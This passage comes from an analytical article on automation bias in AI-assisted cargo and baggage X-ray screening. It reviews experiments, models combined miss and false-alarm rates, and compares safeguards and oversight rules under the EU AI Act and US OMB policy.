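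Earlier studies that they review found similar effects. Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan gave students an aid for finding knives in greyscale X-ray images of bags. The students did better when the aid marked the right place, but missed most of the knives when it marked the wrong one. In breast screening, Alberdi and colleagues and Kunar and colleagues found that radiologists benefited more from correctly placed marks than from misplaced ones. Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that wrong suggestions from software made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

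More encouragingly, screeners in the 2025 experiment found 90 to 93 percent of all bombs, though the aid flagged only 75 percent. Even if they caught every flagged bomb, they must have found at least 60 percent of the unflagged ones. In 2022, aided screeners found only 40 percent of unflagged bombs in trays and 18 percent of those in bags. The most likely reason for the difference is that the 2022 bombs were inside electronic devices, which concealed the wires and detonators that screeners learn to look for. People seem much better at correcting the software's errors when they can recognise the target themselves.

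### How an aid can help overall and still cause misses

These findings do not contradict each other, because an aid has different effects on the targets it flags and those it does not. Let d be the share of contraband loads that the software flags. Let g be the increase in the officer's detection rate for those loads, and l the decrease for the others. The overall change is then:

change in detection rate = d·g − (1 − d)·l

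In a hypothetical example, officers without software find 50 percent of contraband loads. With software, they find 80 percent of the contraband loads it flags and 30 percent of those it does not, so the gain on flagged loads (g) is 30 points and the loss on unflagged loads (l) is 20. If the software flags 80 percent of contraband loads, officers now find 70 percent overall. A trial that counted all finds would correctly show that the software helped, while a trial that looked only at unflagged loads would correctly show that the miss rate had risen from 50 to 70 percent.

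Whether the software helps depends on d, which can change. If smugglers switch to methods that the software seldom detects and d falls to 30 percent, officers find only 45 percent of contraband loads, fewer than they did before they had the software. In this example, the software reduces the share they find whenever d is below 40 percent. An officer used to software that flags most contraband may take a long time to notice that it no longer does.

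A trial that uses easily detected goods can make the software look more helpful than it is in daily work. A useful trial would report officers' detection rates separately for flagged and unflagged contraband, and compare each with the rate for officers who read the same images without the software.

### From cabin bags to containers

None of these experiments tested customs officers on cargo images. Four differences make it hard to carry the numbers over.

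The first is the size of the image and the time available. The screeners had 15 seconds for a cabin bag, or about 240 seconds per cubic metre. An officer at an American portal running at full speed has 72 seconds for a truck, or about one second per cubic metre if it carries a 40-foot container. The officer can't search every part of the load as carefully as a screener searches a bag, so a box that shows where to look is more useful. It may also draw a larger share of the search away from the rest of the image. Both g and l could therefore be larger for cargo than for bags.

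Prevalence was also much higher in the experiments than in cargo. Prohibited items were in 12.5 percent of the images in 2022 and 24 percent in 2025, because the researchers needed enough of them for their statistics. Between a quarter and three-fifths of the flags were correct, whereas the American referrals suggest that the share in cargo may be well below one in a hundred. Screeners ignored about half of the correct flags when 26 to 30 percent of all flags were correct, so customs officers might ignore more. But nobody can calculate how many more from these results, and officers may react differently when they know that contraband is rare and that a miss would be serious.

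The third difference, feedback, may matter most over time. The screeners practised with immediate feedback on each image. Customs officers hear about false alarms but seldom about misses. After a year, an officer may remember hundreds of false alarms but no contraband that the software missed. This would encourage officers to distrust flags and to feel safe about unflagged loads, even if the software missed half of all contraband. Radiologists get somewhat better feedback, because a patient whose tumour they missed may return with symptoms.

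Finally, officers use the software for much longer than Skitka's students used theirs. The students saw 12 failures in about an hour and could learn from the first few. Wickens and colleagues examined the first failure after a run of correct advice, which is closer to the situation of an officer who has worked with the software for months without knowingly seeing it miss anything.

Some findings should carry over to cargo despite these differences. Officers who are better at recognizing the contraband should be better at judging the software's flags, as in baggage screening. Miscues are also relevant because customs software often looks for only a few kinds of goods. A cigarette detector that marks a pallet could distract an officer from a weapon beside it, much as an explosives detector distracted screeners from knives.

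### Training, displays and accountability

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who used the same kind of aid alone or in pairs. All were told that the aid could fail. One group was told that they could check its prompts against the gauges and map, and a second group was told that they had to. A third group was told that they had to check, and was also told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every prompt.

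Explaining the errors had some effect. Students given the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 among those told they could check and 3.31 among those told they had to. They still followed more than two-fifths of the wrong prompts immediately after being taught not to. The instruction to check, the word "Verify" and having a second person present made no significant difference on their own.

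Nothing that Skitka tested significantly reduced omission errors. This makes sense for the "Verify" prompt, which appeared only when the aid gave a prompt and so could not remind anyone to look for an event the aid had missed. A customs display that asked officers to confirm each box would have the same limitation. Working in pairs may have made no significant difference because both members saw the same aid and the co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve. The participants were students in a single session, so longer training with real scan images might still work better.

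Customs services could also display the software's confidence in each result. The airport experiments of 2022 and 2025 did not test this, but they told screeners the aid's overall detection and false-alarm rates. In 2022, screeners still ignored correct flags and passed most of the unflagged bombs. Overall rates give little help with a particular image. A score for each flag could help officers distinguish strong flags from weak ones, if loads with higher scores are in fact more likely to contain contraband. For unflagged loads, however, an officer who sees a risk of "2 percent" may search less than one who sees no number.

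Another common proposal is to hold people accountable. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this relationship only in a later analysis, and it may mean that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible. This finding gives little support to the idea that a customs service can prevent automation bias by declaring the officer responsible for the final decision.

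To prevent screeners from ignoring flags, Huegli and colleagues advised airports in both 2022 and 2025 to send every flagged bag for a further search, without letting the screener dismiss the flag on screen. They still wanted screeners to check the image for other prohibited items. The earlier study of 122 screeners recommended clear instructions on how to respond to flags whenever the yield is below 50 percent.

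Airports can consider such a rule because searching a bag takes little time and newer scanners may soon bring false-alarm rates below 5 percent. A port that can open only 2 percent of its containers could not apply the rule to software that flags 6 percent of them, but it could require a quicker check, such as a second scan or a dog search, before an officer may dismiss a flag. Raising the yield to 50 percent would be even harder because contraband is rare. Even a strict rule about flags would not give officers a reason to look harder at unflagged images.

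## What makes an officer's inspection independent

An officer's final decision is a check on the software only if the officer has a real chance of finding what the software missed. That requires three things:

1. The officer sees the scan image.
2. The officer judges it before seeing the software's output.
3. The officer has the time and the authority to disagree.

A final human decision can lack all three. Suppose an officer sees only the words "low risk, release" on a screen. The scan image is stored elsewhere, trucks are queuing, and the officer would have to call a supervisor to overrule the software. The officer presses "release". The record shows a human decision, but the result would have been the same if the software had opened the barrier itself.

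| Arrangement | Sees the image | Judges before seeing the output | Can disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer reads the image, then sees the software's boxes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if there is time |
| Boxes appear together with the image | Yes | No | Yes, if there is time |
| Automatic clearing, flagged load | Yes | No | Yes, by dismissing the flag |
| Automatic clearing, unflagged load | No | No | Only on other grounds |
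| Officer receives only the software's result | No | No | Rarely |

The Indian system belongs in the second row. When software clears images automatically, officers receive only the images it flagged. Hiding the boxes would not make their reading of those images independent, because they would still know before inspecting each one that the software had flagged it.

Officers with authority to refer loads the software didn't flag can catch contraband it missed. Authority to dismiss flags lets them prevent false alarms, but they can also let through contraband the software had found. A customs service can therefore restrict dismissals, as Huegli and colleagues advised airports to do, without making officers less able to catch the software's misses.

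Officers need time to judge an image independently, and that time is hard to protect. MeriTalk's *CBP Seeks AI/ML Tools to Speed Border Image Analysis* reports that CBP wants to shorten the average examination while scanning more vehicles. If the agency does this by giving officers less time with each image, they may still be formally allowed to disagree with the software but have too little time to find a reason to.

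### How the two miss rates combine

Suppose the software misses 10 percent of contraband loads (s = 0.10) and an officer reading images without its help misses 30 percent (h = 0.30). Suppose also that physical inspection finds the contraband in every load that either of them correctly refers.

If either the software or the officer can trigger a referral, a load gets through only when both miss it. If their errors are statistically independent, the combined miss rate is:

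s·h = 0.10 × 0.30 = 3 percent

Their errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because both work from the same image and dense cargo hides contraband from both. The correlation ρ measures how strongly their misses coincide. It is zero if the software's miss tells us nothing about whether the officer will miss the load too. The combined miss rate is then:

s·h + ρ·√(s(1 − s)·h(1 − h))

If the correlation between the software's and the officer's misses is 0.3, both miss 0.030 + 0.3 × 0.137, or about 7 percent, of contraband loads. Out of 100 contraband loads, the software misses ten. The officer finds seven of those ten if the errors are independent, but about three if the correlation is 0.3. At a correlation of about 0.51, the highest possible with these two miss rates, the officer finds none of them.

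Hiding the software's output stops it from influencing the officer, but it doesn't make the officer's errors statistically independent of the software's. Both are likely to miss a package that barely shows in the image. To reduce this correlation, the customs service needs different evidence, such as a scan from another angle or a search by a dog.

If the officer simply follows the software, the combined miss rate is s, or 10 percent. The officer's own skill makes no difference.

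The result is much worse if the officer reads only flagged images and can dismiss them. The software loses 10 percent of the contraband, and the officer then loses 30 percent of the rest:

s + (1 − s)·h = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 37 percent

This is higher than the 30 percent that the officer would miss by reading every image without software.

The 37 percent figure assumes that officers miss flagged contraband as often as other contraband. They may miss less of it, because the software tends to flag the more visible loads and its box shows where to look. If the officers' misses and the software's misses had a correlation of 0.3, the total would fall to about 33 percent. If officers missed only 10 percent of flagged contraband, the total would be 19 percent. They may also miss more of it. In the 2022 airport experiment, screeners dismissed 42 to 54 percent of correct flags on bombs inside electronic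 devices, and at those rates the total would be 48 to 59 percent.

These procedures also differ in how many innocent loads they send for inspection. The next table compares them, assuming that the software flags 6 percent of innocent loads (a) and an officer reading alone would refer 1 percent (b).

| Procedure | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms per million innocent loads |
|---|---|---|---|
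| Officer reads every image without software | 30% | b = 1% | 10,000 |
| Either can refer, independent errors | 3% | a + b − a·b = 6.9% | 69,400 |
| Either can refer, correlation of 0.3 | 7% | 6.2% | 62,300 |
| Officer follows the software | 10% | a = 6% | 60,000 |
| Officer reads only flagged images and can dismiss them | 37% | a·b = 0.06% | 600 |

The correlated row also uses an assumed correlation of 0.3 for false alarms, because an unusual but innocent load can mislead both the software and the officer. Under the same assumption, the last row would have about 7,700 false alarms instead of 600.

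A port that can inspect only 20,000 of a million loads could not refer every load flagged by either the software or the officer at these rates, so it would have to raise the software's threshold. Suppose the software then flagged 1 percent of innocent loads and missed 25 percent of contraband. The combined false-alarm rate would be about 2 percent, and the combined miss rate would be 7.5 percent if the errors were independent or about 13 percent if they had a correlation of 0.3. Both miss rates are still far lower than the officer's alone, but achieving them requires an officer to read every image.

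### The case for automatic clearing

Customs services turn to automatic clearing because they lack the staff for that. In testimony to the House oversight committee, DHS (2023) warned that reviewing every scan before admission would either slow trade dramatically or require a massive increase in hiring. Anomaly-detection models would instead provide a "comprehensive first-line review", so that officers could concentrate on riskier shipments. The argument has three premises:

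1. Officers cannot read every image.
2. An image that nobody reads catches nothing.
3. The software catches something.

If all three are true, a customs service finds more contraband by running the software on images that would otherwise go unread.

The first premise is true of CBP's present staff, but how many images officers can read depends on how many officers the government pays for. Congress has also considered a bill, the BEST Facilitation Act of 2023, that would let CBP test an additional way of reviewing images as their number grows (Opportimes, *The artificial intelligence in U.S. Customs*, 2025).

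The second premise is nearly true. An unread image doesn't help officers stop a truck as it crosses, but it may become useful later if staff search old scans after a seizure. Scanning may also deter smugglers who don't know that nobody reads the images.

The third premise is easy to satisfy, since the software would need to find only one load of contraband a year. Even that load counts only if somebody acts on the software's flag.

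These premises justify using software on images that would otherwise go unread, but not taking images away from officers who have time to read them. To justify that, a customs service would have to show that officers could find more contraband with the time saved.

### Objections and replies

One objection to this argument is that officers who can't read every image can still read the riskiest ones or a random sample, so automatic clearing should be compared with that. Suppose officers have time to read a fifth of all images, 100 of the loads carry contraband, and officers miss 30 percent of the contraband in the images they read.

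| How officers use their time | Contraband loads in the images they read | Loads they find |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of all images | 20 | 14 |
| Riskiest fifth, chosen from documents and history | 60 (assumed) | 42 |
| Only images flagged by software that detects 90% | 90 | 63 |

Automatic clearing does best in this example, but only because the example assumes very good software. If the software detected less than 60 percent of contraband, officers would find more by reading the riskiest fifth of scans. The published tests give no detection rate for contraband seized from smugglers, so outsiders can't tell whether a real system would reach 60 percent.

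Supporters of clearing can reply that customs services don't have to choose. In this example, software with a 6 percent false-alarm rate leaves officers time to read another 14 percent of images, and they could pick the riskiest unflagged loads. If those included six of the ten loads that the software missed, officers would find about four more, for a total of 67. This is a good reply, but it is an argument for a mixed system in which officers still read some unflagged images.

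Another objection is that software repeats its errors. Officers differ from one another, and the same officer may overlook something one day and notice it the next. A given version of the software normally gives the same image the same score every time, and all ports that use that version share its weaknesses. A miss rate of 10 percent could mean that the software misses a tenth of every kind of contraband, or that it misses one kind completely and finds all the others. In the second case, smugglers whose method works once could keep using it.

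Officers can share weaknesses too, since they go through the same training. Developers can also correct software at every port at once, which is much faster than retraining thousands of people. In its 2023 statement of work, DHS asked suppliers to support continuous performance measurement and to retrain models when the traffic or the model's performance drifts. But developers can correct a miss only after someone discovers it, and under automatic clearing nobody reads the images that might reveal it.

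Reading a small random sample would make repetition riskier for smugglers. Suppose officers read 2 percent of unflagged images and find 70 percent of the contraband visible in them. Any one load would have only a 1.4 percent chance of discovery. A group that sent 50 loads by the same method would have about an even chance of losing at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 51 percent

The third objection is that officers who read only flagged images may lose their sense of what ordinary cargo looks like, and would then be less able to take over when the software fails. On the other hand, they would see contraband more often. In the earlier example of a million containers, about 1 in 670 flagged containers carried contraband, compared with 1 in 10,000 overall. Officers who rush through thousands of ordinary images also may not learn much from them. A customs service could test whether skills decline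 by inserting projected threats into unflagged images before it introduces automatic clearing and again a year later, and comparing how many its officers find.

Automatic clearing is therefore easiest to defend for images that nobody would otherwise read, especially those of simple loads such as empty trailers, and hardest to defend when it replaces officers' existing readings. Either way, the customs service needs some continuing check on the loads the software clears.

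### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Software misses it can reveal | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before the flag is shown | Those visible in the image | An officer's time for each image | Officers rush the first reading and wait for the flag |
| Full reading of random unflagged images | Those visible in the sampled images | An officer's time for each sampled image | The sample contains too few misses to estimate a rate |
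| Random physical inspection | Any that a search can find | About $2,000 for a full search | Ports can afford only small samples |
| Logging disagreements | None by itself | Data storage and analysis | Nobody studies the log, or managers discourage disagreement |
| Referral on other grounds | Any, if a driver, document or dog arouses suspicion | Little extra, since officers already do this | Officers ask fewer questions after a "low risk" result |

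#### Reading before the flag is shown

The viewing software can hide its boxes until the officer has recorded a decision, then show them so the officer can look again. If a box reveals something the officer overlooked, the officer can change "clear" to "refer". The software should make it harder to change "refer" to "clear", for instance by requiring a reason, because the absence of a box could otherwise persuade officers to withdraw correct referrals.

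This procedure takes longer than a single reading with boxes. A customs service that doesn't have time to use it on every image could use it on a random sample and compare the results with those of officers who saw the boxes from the start.

Separate readings can also help estimate how much contraband both readers missed. If the software finds A loads, the officer finds B, and C of these are the same loads, the total number N is roughly:

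N ≈ A·B / C

Suppose the software flags 90 of 100 contraband loads and the officer refers 70. If their errors are independent, 63 loads are on both lists, and the formula gives 90 × 70 / 63 = 100, the correct total. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 67 loads are on both lists and the formula gives only 94. Together the software and the officer have found 93, so the customs service would conclude that one load had got through, when the true number is seven. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. To use the formula at all, officers would have to open every load that either the software or the officer selected.

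#### Random unflagged images

Sending officers some unflagged images for a full reading is particularly useful under automatic clearing, provided that they can't tell them from flagged ones. In the example of a million containers, the software flagged about 60,000. If the system mixed in 20,000 unflagged images, an officer would know that there was a 75 percent chance that an image had been flagged, instead of 100 percent. With 60,000 unflagged images, the chance would fall to 50 percent, but officers would have twice as many images to read as under pure automatic clearing.

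Reviewing 20,000 images at one minute each would take about 330 hours, while fully searching the same number of containers would cost $40 million. But the sample would rarely reveal a miss. The software let ten contraband loads pass in that example, and a random sample of 20,000 cleared images would contain an average of 0.2 of them. Officers might therefore treat reviewing unflagged images as a formality. Adding projected threats to some of these images would give officers a reason to search them and show the customs service whether they do.

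#### Random physical inspection

Physically inspecting randomly chosen containers can reveal contraband that cannot be detected from the scan image. Even a sample too small to measure the miss rate may expose a smuggling method that neither the software nor the officers had recognised.

#### Logging disagreements

A useful log contains the officer's first decision, the software's output, the officer's final decision and the result of any physical inspection. With the false-alarm rates assumed earlier, an officer who judged innocent loads without seeing the flags would agree with the software on about 93 to 95 percent of them. An officer who sees the flags and agrees on 99.9 percent is probably following the software. Each customs service would need to measure its own normal level of agreement, preferably from readings officers make before they see the flag.

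If nobody opened a load, the log can't show who was right about it. Lithuania's DIRVA already stores much of the data such a log needs, while CBP's stand-alone systems cannot link an officer's decision to a scan.

Managers can undermine independent inspection by treating officers' disagreements with the software as mistakes. If officers must justify every referral of an unflagged truck but never have to explain a clearance, following the software becomes the safer choice for them.

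#### Referral on other grounds

Interviews, document checks and dogs don't depend on the scan image, so they are less likely than a second look at the image to fail on the same loads as the software.

An officer's judgment of the driver and documents could become less independent if the officer in the booth learns the software's result before the interview. An officer who sees "low risk" may ask fewer questions. A customs service could prevent this by withholding the result until the officer has recorded an opinion of the driver and documents, though it would need an exception for urgent dangers.

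A port that clears images automatically gets the most independent reading for its money by mixing random unflagged images in with the flagged ones that officers review. It would still need some random physical inspections, because officers and software can both miss the same package.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act governs human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The current wording appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable the overseers to:

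- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop the system

The power to override the system gives officers part of the authority they need. An officer without time to use this power could hardly oversee the system "effectively", but the article sets no minimum time. It also doesn't require officers to judge an image before they see the output. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, and national or EU law can waive this requirement for law enforcement and border control.

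Skitka's second experiment suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy by itself. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. The customs service controls much of the context in which scan software is used, including how many images an officer has to read per hour and who may dismiss a flag.

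Article 14 may not apply to most cargo-scan software. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and its entries on law enforcement and border control mainly concern people, such as software that assesses the risk an individual poses. Checking whether a container holds the declared goods doesn't clearly fit any of these entries. According to Recital 59, which helps interpret the law, systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by customs authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems.

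The legal position could change depending on what the software is used to find. Annex III includes systems that authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people in the context of migration, asylum or border control. Software that searches truck scans for hidden passengers could fall under that wording, even if a cigarette detector used on the same image does not. Software used in a criminal investigation is also harder to describe as part of an administrative proceeding.

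Even where the duties will apply, they are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### What American policy requires

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety, or that have legal, material or binding effects on them. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the classification merely by having an officer give final approval.

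Agencies must assess the likely effects of high-impact AI and, before deployment, test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If a use does not meet the minimum requirements, the agency must safely stop it. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt under certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing. Under the memorandum's advice on buying AI, agencies should ensure that suppliers don't train their systems on the test data. For scan software, that would mean keeping some seizures and test loads from the developers.

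Much depends on what "principal basis" means. If an officer reads a scan image independently and uses the software as a second check, the officer's judgement is the principal basis for the decision. If the officer nearly always follows the software, its output is the principal basis in practice, whatever the official procedure is. Under automatic clearing, only the software analyses the image of an unflagged truck. CBP could still argue that the interview and documents are the principal basis for admitting the truck, but that argument is weaker for contraband that only a scan could reveal.

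The Department of Homeland Security publishes an inventory of its AI uses and classifies each one. CBP accounted for 83 of the uses reported for 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) gives the following classifications for all active uses across the department in January 2026:

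| Classification | Active uses |
|---|---|
| High-impact | 51 |
| Presumed high-impact, but the department determined otherwise | 46 |
| Not high-impact | 108 |

Many of the 46 were at CBP or at Immigration and Customs Enforcement. For most of them, the department's reason was that the technology only supported a decision and was not its principal basis. The same reasoning would apply to scan software that marks images for officers, but only if the officers judge the images for themselves.

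In an earlier inventory, the department similarly classified some tools as not affecting rights because a person reviewed their output. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, objected that people are known to defer to automated results, which makes human review a weaker protection. With logs of disagreements and readings made before the flag is shown, CBP could either answer that objection with evidence or find that it was justified.

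The classification also affects how much the public can learn. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact uses, but the department did not post its updated inventory until July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The requirements FedScoop lists include staff training, monitoring for harm, fail-safes and appeals, but none addresses whether a person forms a judgement before seeing the output. In the update, CBP reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact. It gave no justification in the inventory and deleted the risk-management information it had previously entered, although M-25-21 generally requires agencies to publish a summary and justification of each such decision.
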